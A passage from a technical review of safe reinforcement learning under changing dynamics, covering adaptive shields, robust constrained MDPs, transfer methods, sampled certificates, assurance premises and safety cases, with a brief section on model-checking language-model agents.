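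*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies the same principle to barrier certificates, which are functions that bound the probability of entering an unsafe region. The monitor has a statistical guarantee against false alarms, and an alarm triggers an intervention and an update of the certificate and the policy. This guarantee does not limit the detection delay, which matters more for safety. If detection takes D runs on average and the crash probability during those runs is at most q, the change causes, on average, up to D(q − p) more crashes than the threshold p permits. Engineers need to know q to bound this number, but by assumption the environment has already left the sets that were supposed to provide it.

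A monitor also can't detect changes in places the robot doesn't visit. If the robot always takes the detour, its data won't show the landslide, but the shield still allows the cut, and the robot may take it after the next policy update. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) describes such cases as a failure of passive detection that a better statistical test can't fix, and uses deliberate interventions instead. *DARLING* (2026), a method for keeping reward high in changing environments, forces the agent to probe at regular intervals, and its analysis treats false alarms and late detection as separate errors. After the landslide, each probe of the cut carries a 12 per cent risk of a crash, so frequent probing shortens the delay in detection but adds danger.

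### Shields that estimate the new dynamics

Most adaptive shields update their model but don't account for changes in the environment. Brorholt and colleagues assume a static environment and recompute their shield only because their estimates improve. Heck and colleagues point out that shields built on learned models can give provable safety if the model has a formal accuracy guarantee. That guarantee no longer holds once the environment leaves the uncertainty sets.

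Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, instead design a shield for robots whose mass, friction or gravity may differ from one episode to the next. Before deployment, they train a set of neural networks on recorded transitions, and a weighted sum of these networks predicts the next state. During deployment, the shield works as follows:

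1. It fits the weights to recent transitions, which takes little computation and no retraining.
2. If the robot is far from every hazard, it lets the policy act freely.
3. Otherwise it draws several candidate actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each.
4. It allows only actions whose predicted distance from danger exceeds a margin. If there are none, it takes the action with the best score.

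The margin comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting an error bound so that only a chosen share δ of recent prediction errors exceeds it. The experiments use δ = 0.02.

The theorem bounds the long-run share of time steps with a violation by δ + ε(1 − δ), where ε is an unspecified number between 0 and 1 that allows for moments without a safe action. If a safe action is always available, the bound is δ. If ε = 1, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. Even a bound of δ is much weaker than a threshold on the whole run, since a rate of 0.02 permits 20 violations in 1,000 steps. The theorem also assumes that the prediction errors stay within the margin with probability at least 1 − δ at every step. This assumption is least likely to hold just after a change, when the predictions still reflect the old dynamics. Kwon and colleagues give no bound on how long the margin needs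 to recover.

The tests of the shield used two simulated robots with four tasks each. The hidden parameters were drawn from [0.3, 1.7] in training and from [0.15, 0.3] and [1.7, 2.5] in testing, which also had more obstacles. Combining the shield with a change to the training objective that steers the policy away from unsafe regions gave a better balance of reward and violations than six other safe learning algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true hidden parameters. An episode of one navigation task took 5.05 seconds instead of 3.94. The robots were close enough to a hazard to need the full check in 7 to 29 per cent of steps.

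These results come from three training seeds per method. Kwon and colleagues draw the parameters once per episode, so the tests cover new fixed environments but not changes during an episode.

### Staying safe on earlier tasks

A robot that adapts to a new environment may later have to return to the old one. Further training changes the parameters of its neural network, and the robot may lose its ability to avoid the old dangers. A shield would still block the unsafe actions, but without one the robot's safety depends on what the network has retained.

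In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) compute a region of network parameters in which every policy is safe on the old task. They call this region a Rashomon set, a term from research on models that fit the same data about equally well. It is in effect a secure set with threshold zero, described by network parameters instead of actions or budgets.

The method needs a function that labels an action in a state as unsafe if it can lead to a bad state in the next step. Engineers can often write such a rule without knowing the transition probabilities, for example "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe". The algorithm, SafeAdapt, then has three phases:

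1. List every state of the old task in which at least one action is unsafe, together with its safe actions.
2. Find the largest box around the trained parameters in which the network prefers a safe action in every listed state. The box allows each parameter θᵢ to move by at most αᵢ in either direction, and the program maximises Σ log αᵢ.
3. Train on the new task with any gradient-based algorithm. After each step, move every parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

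In phase 2, the program verifies infinitely many networks at once with interval bound propagation, which passes the ranges of the parameters through the network layer by layer and obtains a range for every output. Since "the most probable action is safe" is a yes-or-no condition that can't be optimized with gradients, the program uses the total probability of the safe actions instead. If a state has m safe actions and their total probability exceeds m/(1 + m), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + m), while all unsafe actions together have less than that. The most probable action must therefore be safe. With two safe actions, for example, the total has to exceed 2/3. The program applies the threshold for the largest m in the list to every state.

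The theorem guarantees that throughout training, the robot never chooses an unsafe action on the old task. It has four conditions: the states and actions are finite, every listed state has a safe action, the original policy passes the test in phase 2, and the robot always takes its most probable action. The last condition rules out exploration on the old task, because a policy that samples its actions can still pick an unsafe one.

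Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, and in Poisoned Apple it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. In the new task, the holes or apples are in different places. The comparison includes both unrestricted PPO training and elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task but sets no hard limit on them. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

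| Environment and method | Old task: states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | −0.04 |
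| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

After unrestricted training in Frozen Lake, the agent's choice was unsafe in only 12 per cent of the listed states, but 90 per cent of episodes on the old task ended in a hole, because one bad state on the agent's usual path is enough to cause a fall. In Poisoned Apple, the forgotten states were not on the agent's usual path, so every episode was safe under every method and the certificate made no visible difference.

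SafeAdapt does less well on the new task in larger lakes. On a grid of 8 by 8 cells, it was still perfectly safe on the old task, compared with safe choices in 49 per cent of the listed states after unrestricted training and 79 per cent with EWC. But its success rate on the new task fell to 0.88, compared with 1.00 for both other methods. Ten runs that each succeed or fail cannot average 0.88, which looks more like seven successes in eight, so the results at this size may come from fewer runs than the table implies. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the box contains a good policy for the new task, and looser bounds in larger networks make the box smaller.

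Anisimov and colleagues describe the region as certified within the distribution of the demonstration data, meaning the list from phase 1. This does not limit the certificate in the grids, because the list contains every state with an unsafe action. In an environment too large to enumerate, engineers would have to use a sample of states, and the certificate would not cover the others. Where a complete list exists, they could also use it as a shield that blocks unsafe actions while the robot runs. This gives the same safety on the old task without confining the parameters to a box. Anisimov and colleagues object that such a shield relies on intervention at runtime and can hide that the network has forgotten what was safe. Their experiments do not compare the method with a shield.

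SafeAdapt would certify nothing on the crossing, since no state there has a safe action. The certificate also doesn't protect the robot in its new environment, where it may fall into any number of holes while it learns. Protecting it there requires a shield built for the new task. Even on the old task, the certificate holds only while the labels are up to date. If a new hole opens in the old lake, the robot may walk into it even when following a policy from the middle of the box.

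## Training one policy to stay safe in new environments

Engineers can train a single policy that is safe across many environments, instead of certifying a set of policies before learning begins. They usually train it in a simulator, where safety violations cause no damage, and move only the trained policy to the real world.

### Robust constrained MDPs

A robust constrained MDP is an RMDP with a cost for each step and a limit d on the total. The agent solves

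maximise min J(π, P) subject to max C(π, P) ≤ d,

where C is the expected discounted sum of costs, and both the minimum and the maximum are over P in 𝒫. The P that hurts the reward most may differ from the P that causes the highest cost. If the only cost is 1 for a crash and the agent does not discount it, the constraint is w(π) ≤ p, which is what a secure set demands of each of its members.

Most algorithms for this problem use a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price:

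L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d),

where J(π) and C(π) are now the worst-case values and λ ≥ 0 is the price of one unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between changing the policy to raise L and changing the price by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose the ford saves the robot 6 minutes on the crossing and the cut saves 5, ignoring time lost to crashes. With λ = 0, the best policy is ford then cut, whose worst-case crash probability of 0.1258 is 0.0358 over the limit. With η = 100, each update adds 3.58 to λ. The robot gives up the cut only when λ passes 5/0.0564, or about 88.7.

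| Update | λ | Best policy at this price | Worst-case crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ford, then cut | 0.1258 |
| 25 | 85.9 | ford, then cut | 0.1258 |
| 26 | 89.5 | ford, then detour | 0.0694 |
| 27 | 87.4 | ford, then cut | 0.1258 |
| 28 | 91.0 | ford, then detour | 0.0694 |

The first 25 policies all break the limit. After that the penalty stays near 88.7, and in the long run 36.5 per cent of the policies still take the ford and then the cut. The average over these later policies is exactly 0.09, so a robot would be safe if it drew one of them at random before each run, but might not be if it kept the last policy.

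Starting with a high penalty only delays the problem. If λ starts at 200, the first 26 policies are safe, but the 27th takes the ford and then the cut. Smaller steps and more gradual policy updates reduce the swings, but the algorithm still learns where the limit is by exceeding it.

### Mirror descent

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) adds an explicit adversary to this scheme. In each round, the algorithm improves the policy, then shifts the transition probabilities within the uncertainty set to make the Lagrangian worse for the agent, and then updates the Lagrange multiplier. Mirror descent penalises large changes in the policy, which keeps the steps stable.

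If the algorithm can compute all values exactly, its distance from the best robust Lagrangian value after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T. If it has to estimate the values from T samples, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/3), so halving the error takes about eight times as many samples. The sample-based result assumes small uncertainty sets and an adversary that needs no samples of its own.

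The theorem's bound on the cost matters most for safety. It limits the average cost over all rounds, as in the crossing example, so the cost in a single round can exceed d. It also measures the cost under the probabilities the adversary chose in each round. The adversary chooses them to worsen the sum of reward and weighted cost, so its choice may not be the most dangerous P in the set.

The experiments trained agents on three simulated tasks and tested them under distorted dynamics. In Cartpole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and has to keep the cart slow. It manages one inventory in the second task and three in the third. The table gives the penalised return, which equals the ordinary return when the agent respects the limit and drops steeply when it doesn't. The first number is the mean over all test environments, and the second is the return in the worst one.

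| Training method | Cartpole, 20,000 steps | Cartpole, 200,000 steps | Three inventories, 400,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror descent, no adversary | 35.0; 13.8 | 35.0; −28.3 | −1,146.3; −4,663.6 |
| mirror descent, adversary | 33.8; 24.0 | 36.5; 13.1 | −928.3; −3,117.7 |
| PPO, adversary | −39.4; −387.5 | 32.1; −35.6 | −2,285.9; −5,397.1 |
| Monte Carlo mirror descent, adversary | −287.7; −419.5 | 29.1; 21.9 | −7,146.9; −11,310.6 |

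Training against an adversary raised the worst result in every column and lowered the mean little or not at all. But ten times as much training on Cartpole lowered the new method's worst result from 24.0 to 13.1, and an older Monte Carlo method then did better in the worst environment. With a single inventory, the adversary made no useful difference. After 400,000 steps, most of the constrained methods ended near −838 with or without an adversary, and they exceeded the limit on average.

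Bossens and Nitanda warn that even their extensive tests may have missed the worst environment. The word *robust* in the name of such a method refers to its training objective, and tests can only check how well the trained policy meets that objective in a sample of environments.

### When no price gives the right policy

The Lagrangian method relies on strong duality, which means that the best value under the constraint equals the best value when the constraint is replaced by a suitably weighted penalty for violating it. Ordinary constrained MDPs have this property under standard conditions, but *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that robust constrained MDPs may not.

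Their example has two states. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in the first, but must spend some time in the second. The action "stay" keeps it in the first state, while "go" takes it to the second with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. It always returns from the second state to the first. Suppose the discount factor is 0.5 and the discounted time in the second state must be at least 0.1. The reward is lowest when "go" succeeds with probability 0.75, but the constraint is hardest to meet when that probability is 0.25.

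The best memoryless policy picks "go" with probability 0.42 and has a worst-case return of 1.727, but no value of the Lagrange multiplier makes this policy optimal. When the multiplier is below about 2.45, the optimal policy is never to go, which violates the constraint, and when it is above that, the optimal policy is always to go, which gives up more reward than necessary. At the critical multiplier, the Lagrangian value is 1.755, which is 0.028 higher than the best memoryless policy's return, so strong duality fails.

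The gap in this example comes from restricting the agent to memoryless policies. An agent that chose between "never go" and "always go" at random at the start, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, would meet the constraint and earn 1.755. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues that proves strong duality for a different class of policies.

The result still matters for algorithms that search among memoryless policies, such as the mirror-descent method. Bossens and Nitanda claim that the gap is zero whenever some policy stays strictly within the limit. The two-state example satisfies that condition but has a nonzero gap. It is unclear how much of their convergence proof depends on the claim.

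Ma and colleagues weigh costs against reward without a Lagrange multiplier. Their algorithm estimates the current policy's worst-case reward and costs. If an estimated cost is over its limit, the next update tries to reduce only that cost. Otherwise, the update tries to increase the reward, and the algorithm stores the best policy so far whose estimated costs are within the limits. This prevents it from returning a policy that it has estimated to be over a limit, but it starts reducing a cost only after a policy has exceeded the limit.

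The returned policy may also exceed the limit by a tolerance. Part of this tolerance is proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, and more training doesn't remove that part. The first version of the paper left it out, and the authors corrected the theorem after discussion in peer review. In a small grid world, the algorithm learned a long route that stays safe when the ground is slippery, while its non-robust predecessor learned the shortest route.

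*TCRL* (2026) instead trains a neural network to predict the worst-case cost under disturbances of limited size. It applies the cost limit to this prediction, so the constraint is only as reliable as the network.

### Disturbing actions to prepare for transfer

All these methods need to know the uncertainty set during training. Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that engineers have a controlled environment, such as a simulator, and know nothing about the dynamics of the target environment. Their method has two stages:

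1. In the controlled environment, train a policy called the guide to move around while keeping the expected cost below a limit. There is no task yet, so the guide earns a bonus for the distance it covers. Without the bonus it could satisfy the limit by standing still.
2. In the target environment, use the guide to train a second policy, the student, on the real task. The student acts until a step incurs a cost, and the guide then controls the robot for the rest of the episode. The student also earns reward for imitating the guide, with a weight that rises when costs are too high.

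The program disturbs the guide's actions during training to prepare the guide for unknown dynamics. The robot executes a weighted average of the guide's action (weight 1 − α) and a disturbance (weight α). The disturbance is either random noise or the action of an adversary that tries to raise the cost. A third variant does not disturb the actions and instead rewards the guide for behaving more randomly.

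The idea is that a heavier robot or a more slippery floor has much the same effect as a distorted command. The similarity is limited, because a disturbed action can't produce an outcome that no action in the controlled environment produces. Under the point estimates for the crossing, no action on the hill has a crash probability above 0.05, so no disturbance could prepare the robot for a landslide that raises the cut's crash probability to 0.12.

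#### The theorem

The theorem concerns the guide and assumes that the two environments have the same actions, that engineers can translate each state of the target environment into a state of the controlled one without losing information about costs, and that no two possible target dynamics differ by more than some number ε.

If the target's cost limit is at least as high as the controlled environment's, there is a distance δ such that any guide that is safe under all dynamics within δ of the controlled environment is also safe under all possible target dynamics. The proof reuses the inclusion argument by setting δ to the largest distance between the controlled environment and any possible target, so that every target lies inside the region where the guide is safe.

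The boundedness assumption excludes very little, because two probability distributions never differ by more than 2 in L1 distance, and so every uncertainty set is bounded by that measure. The difficulty is in δ, which engineers can't compute without knowing the target. Zubia and colleagues acknowledge that if δ is large, there may be no guide that is safe at that distance. They also know of no general formula for the α that achieves a given δ, and choose α by experiment.

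The theorem doesn't cover the student. The guide takes over only after the first cost, so the scheme suits tasks where a few small costs are tolerable, but not the crossing, where the first cost is the crash.

#### The experiments

The experiments use a simulated robot that drives around hazards in three environments of increasing difficulty. To test robustness, Zubia and colleagues varied the robot's mass and friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times their training values, which gave 64 combinations. The table shows the expected cost of some guides in the worst combination and on average.

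| Guide | One hazard, limit 5 | Five hazards, limit 8 | Eight hazards and eight vases, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no disturbance | 805.1; 316.7 | 862.6; 268.6 | 536.9; 89.3 |
| noise, α = 0.12 | 873.5; 438.1 | 842.8; 179.2 | 89.7; 34.2 |
| noise, α = 0.23 | 2.3; 0.2 | 91.3; 21.5 | 286.2; 126.5 |
| noise, α = 0.29 | 3.2; 0.1 | 95.7; 18.1 | 859.0; 168.2 |
| adversary, α = 0.29 | 38.5; 2.7 | 233.8; 52.6 | 699.5; 143.7 |

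The right disturbance reduced the worst-case cost in the easiest environment from 805.1 to 2.3. But only two guides in the paper's results stayed within the limit in the worst combination, both in that environment, with noise of 0.23 and 0.29. In the two harder environments, no guide met the limit even on average.

More disturbance did not reliably help, and some disturbed guides did worse than the undisturbed one. The results come from a single batch of guides, so Zubia and colleagues caution against using them to compare values of α.

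A robust guide does not always lower a student's costs early in training. Zubia and colleagues compared costs in the first round of guided training with those of a student that learns from scratch. They tested students with a randomised policy and students with a deterministic policy plus strong noise. In the easiest environment, the guide with α = 0.29 lowered the deterministic student's cost by 86.5 per cent on average and by 62.8 per cent in the worst combination. It lowered the randomised student's cost by 18.8 per cent on average, but nearly tripled it in the worst combination. Every guide led to a higher cost for randomised students in the worst combination than learning from scratch.

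The most encouraging result comes from a full training run in the environment with five hazards, with 1.5 times the original mass and half the original friction. A student with the noise-trained guide (α = 0.29) incurred almost no safety cost from the start and earned more reward early on than a student whose guide was trained without noise. This shows that transfer with almost no violations is possible under difficult dynamics, though the paper reports such a run for only one combination of mass and friction.

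### Certifying a policy on sampled environments

None of the training methods so far certifies its result for environments that the engineers have not seen. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, by Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, adds a certificate after training. It assumes that each environment depends on parameters, such as the strength of the wind, and that nature draws these from a fixed but unknown distribution. The method has four steps:

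1. Sample a number of environments and split them into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train a policy on the training set with any algorithm.
3. In each verification environment, record runs, learn an interval MDP from them and compute the policy's worst-case performance on it.
4. Take the lowest of these values as the guaranteed performance, and bound the probability ε that a fresh environment gives a lower one.

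The last step is simplest when the engineers know each sampled environment exactly. Consider the worst share ε of all environments. The chance that N independent samples all miss this share is (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to a permitted error η gives

ε = 1 − η^(1/N),

which is about 0.015 for 300 environments and a confidence of 99 per cent. According to the paper, earlier work by Rickard and colleagues certifies policies in this setting, with fully known samples.

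If the engineers learn each environment from data, some of the interval MDPs may be wrong. In the experiments, each has an error probability of 0.0001, so the probability that at least one of the 300 is wrong could be as high as 0.03, which is more than the 0.01 allowed. The theorem therefore allows a few to be wrong and treats them as discarded samples, which raises the bound to 0.027.

In one benchmark, a drone must reach a target zone without hitting an obstacle. The certificate guaranteed a success probability of 0.71, and the true lowest value among the sampled environments was 0.711. In 1,000 fresh environments, the policy fell below the guarantee in 0.3 per cent of cases, within the bound of 2.7 per cent. Engineers can certify a higher performance by ignoring the worst few verification environments, but ignoring ten of them raises the bound on ε, the probability of falling below the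 guarantee, to 7.5 per cent.

The bound on ε depends on the number of environments and not on the size of the model or the kind of policy, so it also applies to neural networks. But a small ε requires many environments. Certifying ε = 0.001 at 99 per cent confidence takes 4,603, even if the engineers know each one exactly.

### Most environments or every environment

If engineers verify the policy "bridge then cut" at 300 rivers in this way and find that its worst-case crash probability is at most 0.09 at each, they can say with 99 per cent confidence that this probability exceeds 0.09 at no more than 2.7 per cent of rivers. With a secure set, they can instead say that every policy in the set has a crash probability of at most 0.09 at every river inside the uncertainty sets.

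The first claim does not limit the crash probability on the remaining rivers. If a company sends one robot to each of 1,000 new rivers, up to 27 robots on average may be on rivers where the crash probability exceeds 0.09, and these robots may crash on every run. Averaged over all rivers, the crash probability of a run can reach 0.027 + 0.973 × 0.09, or about 0.115.

The claim about most rivers can still be more useful. To cover every river, the intervals must include the most dangerous ford and the most dangerous cut anywhere, and the worst case combines them even if no single river has both. One extreme river can make every fast route unacceptable. The sampled certificate evaluates each river separately and lets engineers decide how many extreme ones to tolerate. Unlike a secure set, which needs no distribution, it requires future rivers to come from the same distribution as the sampled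 ones.

The certificate also covers only one policy. By the union bound, engineers could certify 1,000 policies on the same verification set by giving each an error allowance of 0.00001. For 300 exactly known rivers, this raises ε only from 0.015 to 0.038. But they would have to choose all 1,000 policies before looking at the verification set, and a learning agent keeps producing new policies.

### One policy or a set

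The clearest advantage of a secure set is that the agent can learn safely in the real environment. Lagrangian training has to violate the safety limit to find it, so it should be done in a simulator. The advantage of a secure set is smaller if collecting the data for the uncertainty sets is itself dangerous.

A secure set also stays valid when the reward changes, while a single policy has to be retrained in the simulator and certified again. The guides of Zubia and colleagues fall in between, since they are trained without a task and can help train students for many tasks.

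Training one policy has an advantage over computing secure sets in complex environments. The robot in the transfer experiments reads up to 44 sensor values in the controlled environment. Dividing each into ten ranges would produce 10⁴⁴ states, far too many for the methods that compute secure sets, unless engineers find a much smaller safety abstraction. A neural network can learn directly from the sensor values.

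The strength of the guarantee depends partly on what engineers do after training. A Lagrangian method gives no certificate for its last policy. If the RMDP is small enough, engineers can compute w(π) for that policy with robust value iteration, and if the result is at most p, the policy is as safe as any member of a secure set. Otherwise, they can evaluate the policy on sampled environments, which gives a weaker guarantee.

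Engineers can also combine both approaches by training a policy in a simulator and then running it behind a shield. The shield provides the safety guarantee, and it seldom has to intervene if the policy is well trained.

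## What the formal assurance rests on

The soundness theorem for a shield bounds the probability of a bad state in a mathematical model. To conclude that a real robot will rarely come to harm at a real river, engineers also need premises that connect the model to the river:

1. The specification captures the harm, so whenever harm occurs, the run violates the formula.
2. The shield observes the state correctly.
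3. The safety abstraction keeps everything that affects the harm.
4. The true transition probabilities lie in the uncertainty sets.
5. The program computes the shield correctly, and the robot carries out only what the shield allows.

If all five premises hold, the probability of harm in a run is at most p, whichever allowed policy the robot follows. The theorem proves this conditional statement, but not the premises.

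### How each premise can fail

The formula for the crossing is G ¬crash. Suppose the software sets the label "crash" only when something presses the robot's bumper. A robot that sinks in the ford without touching anything then satisfies the formula, and the proof is still correct. The proof takes the formula as given, so it cannot show that the formula captures what safety requires. Engineers can look for gaps by doing a hazard analysis, a systematic search for what could go wrong, and by testing whether the formula counts recorded accidents as violations.

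Observation fails if, for example, fog makes the robot mistake the cut for the detour in one of 20 attempts to take the detour. The budget shield lets a robot that has taken the ford use the cut with probability 0.365, which brings its worst-case crash probability to the threshold of 0.09. The mistakes raise the probability of ending up on the cut to 0.397 and the worst-case crash probability to 0.0918, above the threshold. Engineers can measure how often the sensors err and include the errors in the model. The detour then has a worst-case risk of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 0.013 instead of 0.01, and the proof covers the mistakes, provided the measured error rate is right for the fog at the river.

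A missing feature can make the abstraction wrong even if all the recorded frequencies look right. Suppose the battery is low in half of all runs, and the ford's crash probability is 0.10 with a low battery and 0.01 with a full one. Engineers who leave out the battery measure an average of 0.055, which is inside their interval of [0.02, 0.06]. But the agent can see the battery level and may take the ford only when it is low, then use the cut as often as the shield permits. When the battery is full, it may take the bridge and the cut. If the other probabilities are at the upper ends of their intervals, this agent crashes in 10.4 per cent of runs.

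Engineers can look for such features by comparing crash frequencies at different battery levels. If they have a full model, they can also prove that the abstraction preserves the model's safety-relevant behaviour, but not that the model includes every relevant feature of the world.

The dynamics premise has the most mathematical support, because confidence intervals bound the probability that sampling error makes it false. It can still be false if, for example, the data come from a simulated robot with new tyres and the real robot has worn ones. Field trials and runtime monitors can provide evidence about the real dynamics.

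Execution fails if the robot moves between the sensor reading and the shield's decision, or if a software fault lets a blocked command reach the motors. Engineers can test for both. The computation is easier to verify. Engineers don't have to trust the whole solver, because a short separate program can check that the bound β satisfies Tβ ≤ β.

The program that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested also differs from the shield in their optimality theorem. It adds the same margin to β in every next state, capping the budget at 1. Like the earlier shield for known probabilities, it uses the same budgets for every action the robot might draw. The program is therefore more restrictive than the theorem requires, but still sound.

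Doubts about the premises add up. Suppose the engineers accept a 5 per cent chance that the true dynamics lie outside the sets and judge each of the other four premises to have a 2 per cent chance of being false. By the union bound, all five hold with probability at least 0.87, so the probability of harm in a run is at most 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.09, or about 0.208. Lowering p from 0.09 to 0.01 would reduce this bound only to 0.139. At that point, better evidence for the premises is worth more than a stricter threshold.

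### A safety case for a delivery vehicle

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building safety cases for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to reinforcement learning, as AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Each of the six stages of AMLAS-RL produces part of the argument, and the team can have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. The paper does not use the five premises above, but its stages correspond to them roughly as follows.

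| Stage | What the team produces | Premises it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | safety requirements for the component | specification |
| 2. Safety requirements | the same requirements in a form that engineers can implement | specification |
| 3. Data management | requirements for the simulator, and plans for training, testing and verification | observation, dynamics |
| 4. Model learning | a trained policy, a development log and internal test results | none directly |
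| 5. Verification | independent tests and, where possible, a formal analysis | abstraction |
| 6. Deployment | integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | observation, dynamics, execution |

A soundness proof belongs in stage 5, where it links the requirements from the first two stages to the agent's behaviour. The verification team writes its own plan, which the developers cannot see while they build the system, so they cannot tune the policy to the tests.

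The worked example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has enough energy for 250 steps, and in that time it has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage the load. According to a hazard analysis, spending about 20 steps in the zones creates a substantial risk to the goods. Collisions matter partly because people would have to recover the damaged vehicle, at some risk to themselves. The team trains a neural network that reads 48 range measurements and sets the speed of each wheel.

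The developers run 1,000 missions with randomly placed objects. The verification team runs 500 more, plus 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also uses 5,000 runs to estimate a Markov chain, which models the vehicle with its trained policy making every choice, and analyses the chain with PRISM.

| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random verification | Start near obstacle | Markov chain |
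|---|---|---|---|---|
| reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| collide in at most 10% of missions | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle meets every requirement except when it starts near the obstacle, where it misses two. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to stage 3 to reconsider the plans. The targeted tests revealed a weakness that the random tests and the formal analysis had missed because they averaged over starting points. If the real loading bay were next to an obstacle, a proof about that average would not show that the vehicle meets its requirements there.

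Even the passing results give weaker assurance than they appear to. With 304 successes in 500 missions, the true success rate could be as low as about 57 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the team checks the average. An average of 15.51 could result even if nearly three quarters of the missions broke the limit by spending 21 steps in the zones and the rest spent none. The Markov chain uses observed frequencies without intervals, so its results do not account for sampling error.

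The specification needs its own review because a model checker can't detect a wrongly written requirement. The published formulas contain an apparent misprint of this kind. They define code 2 as a collision and code 3 as reaching the goal, then require code 2 with probability at least 0.6 and code 3 with probability at most 0.1. A vehicle would have to collide in most missions to satisfy them. The reported results fit the intended meaning.

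The Markov chain describes a single trained policy, so the team has to build a new chain after retraining. A secure set would let the team retrain the vehicle without repeating the proof. Imrie and colleagues mention a shield only as a possible remedy for faults found during deployment. Since the vehicle failed stage 5, they describe stage 6 as a plan. They also assume that the simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which leaves the dynamics premise untested. They intend to address the gap between simulation and reality with a physical robot.

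### The cost of large models

In each sweep, robust value iteration goes through every state, every action and every possible next state. If each action has k possible next states, a sweep takes about |S| × |A| × k multiplications, plus the time to sort the next states. If any state might follow any other, k equals |S|, and the number of multiplications grows with the square of the number of states. The total number of samples needed is |S| × |A| times the number for each state and action.

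Suppose a robot's situation has six features, each with ten possible values, and the robot has ten actions, each with ten possible next states. Two of the features are irrelevant to safety. The table assumes 1,000 sweeps and 20,000 samples per state and action, the largest number of samples Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used in their experiments.

| | All six features | Four features |
|---|---|---|
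| States | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| State-action pairs | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Multiplications | 100 billion | 1 billion |
| Samples | 200 billion | 2 billion |
| Sampling time at a million simulated steps per second | 2.3 days | 33 minutes |
| Sampling time on one real robot at one step per second | about 6,300 years | about 63 years |

At a billion multiplications per second, value iteration on the full model takes under two minutes, not counting the sorting. This is consistent with the prototype of Meggendorfer and colleagues, which solved models with a million states in under a minute. Sampling takes far longer, and on a real robot it is not feasible even for the small model. An automaton for a temporal rule adds computation to value iteration but doesn't require more samples, because the engineers already know how the automaton moves.

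Each irrelevant feature that the engineers remove reduces both requirements by a factor of ten. One of the media-streaming tasks of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues has 44,440 possible observations and two actions. Leaving out the fill level of the buffer, which affects the reward but not safety, reduces the model to 2,222 states. At 20,000 samples per state-action pair, the total falls from 1.8 billion to 89 million. In their Pacman environment, coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways across the 28 free cells for each position of Pacman and the ghost. The abstraction without coins has 4,624 states, whereas the full model could have more than a trillion.

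Long runs also need more samples for each pair. Suppose any action of the robot with six features might cause a crash, but none has in 20,000 trials of each. Dividing an error allowance of 0.05 among the model's 100 million transitions gives an upper bound of about 0.0011 on each action's crash probability. In the worst case, 67 per cent of 1,000-step runs would then include a crash. To lower that to 9 per cent, the engineers need about 234,000 samples per pair, or 186,000 in the model with four features. They would save far more samples if they knew that most actions cannot cause a crash, but they would have to learn that from another source.

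### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 apply learned Markov models or related methods to such agents, but none of those described here computes a secure set of policies.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a proof of concept with an agent that repairs software. A developer defines states such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug", and the actions correspond to the agent's tools. While the agent works, AgentGuard learns an MDP from observed frequencies and passes it to Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM, to estimate quantities such as the probability of a successful repair. The paper gives no measurements of safety or accuracy.

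In one example, the agent searches the code after 75 per cent of its hypotheses and looks for similar function calls after the other 25. These percentages describe how the agent chooses, whereas the transition probabilities of an MDP describe what happens after a choice. Engineers need to distinguish the two to prove anything about policies that the agent has not yet tried.

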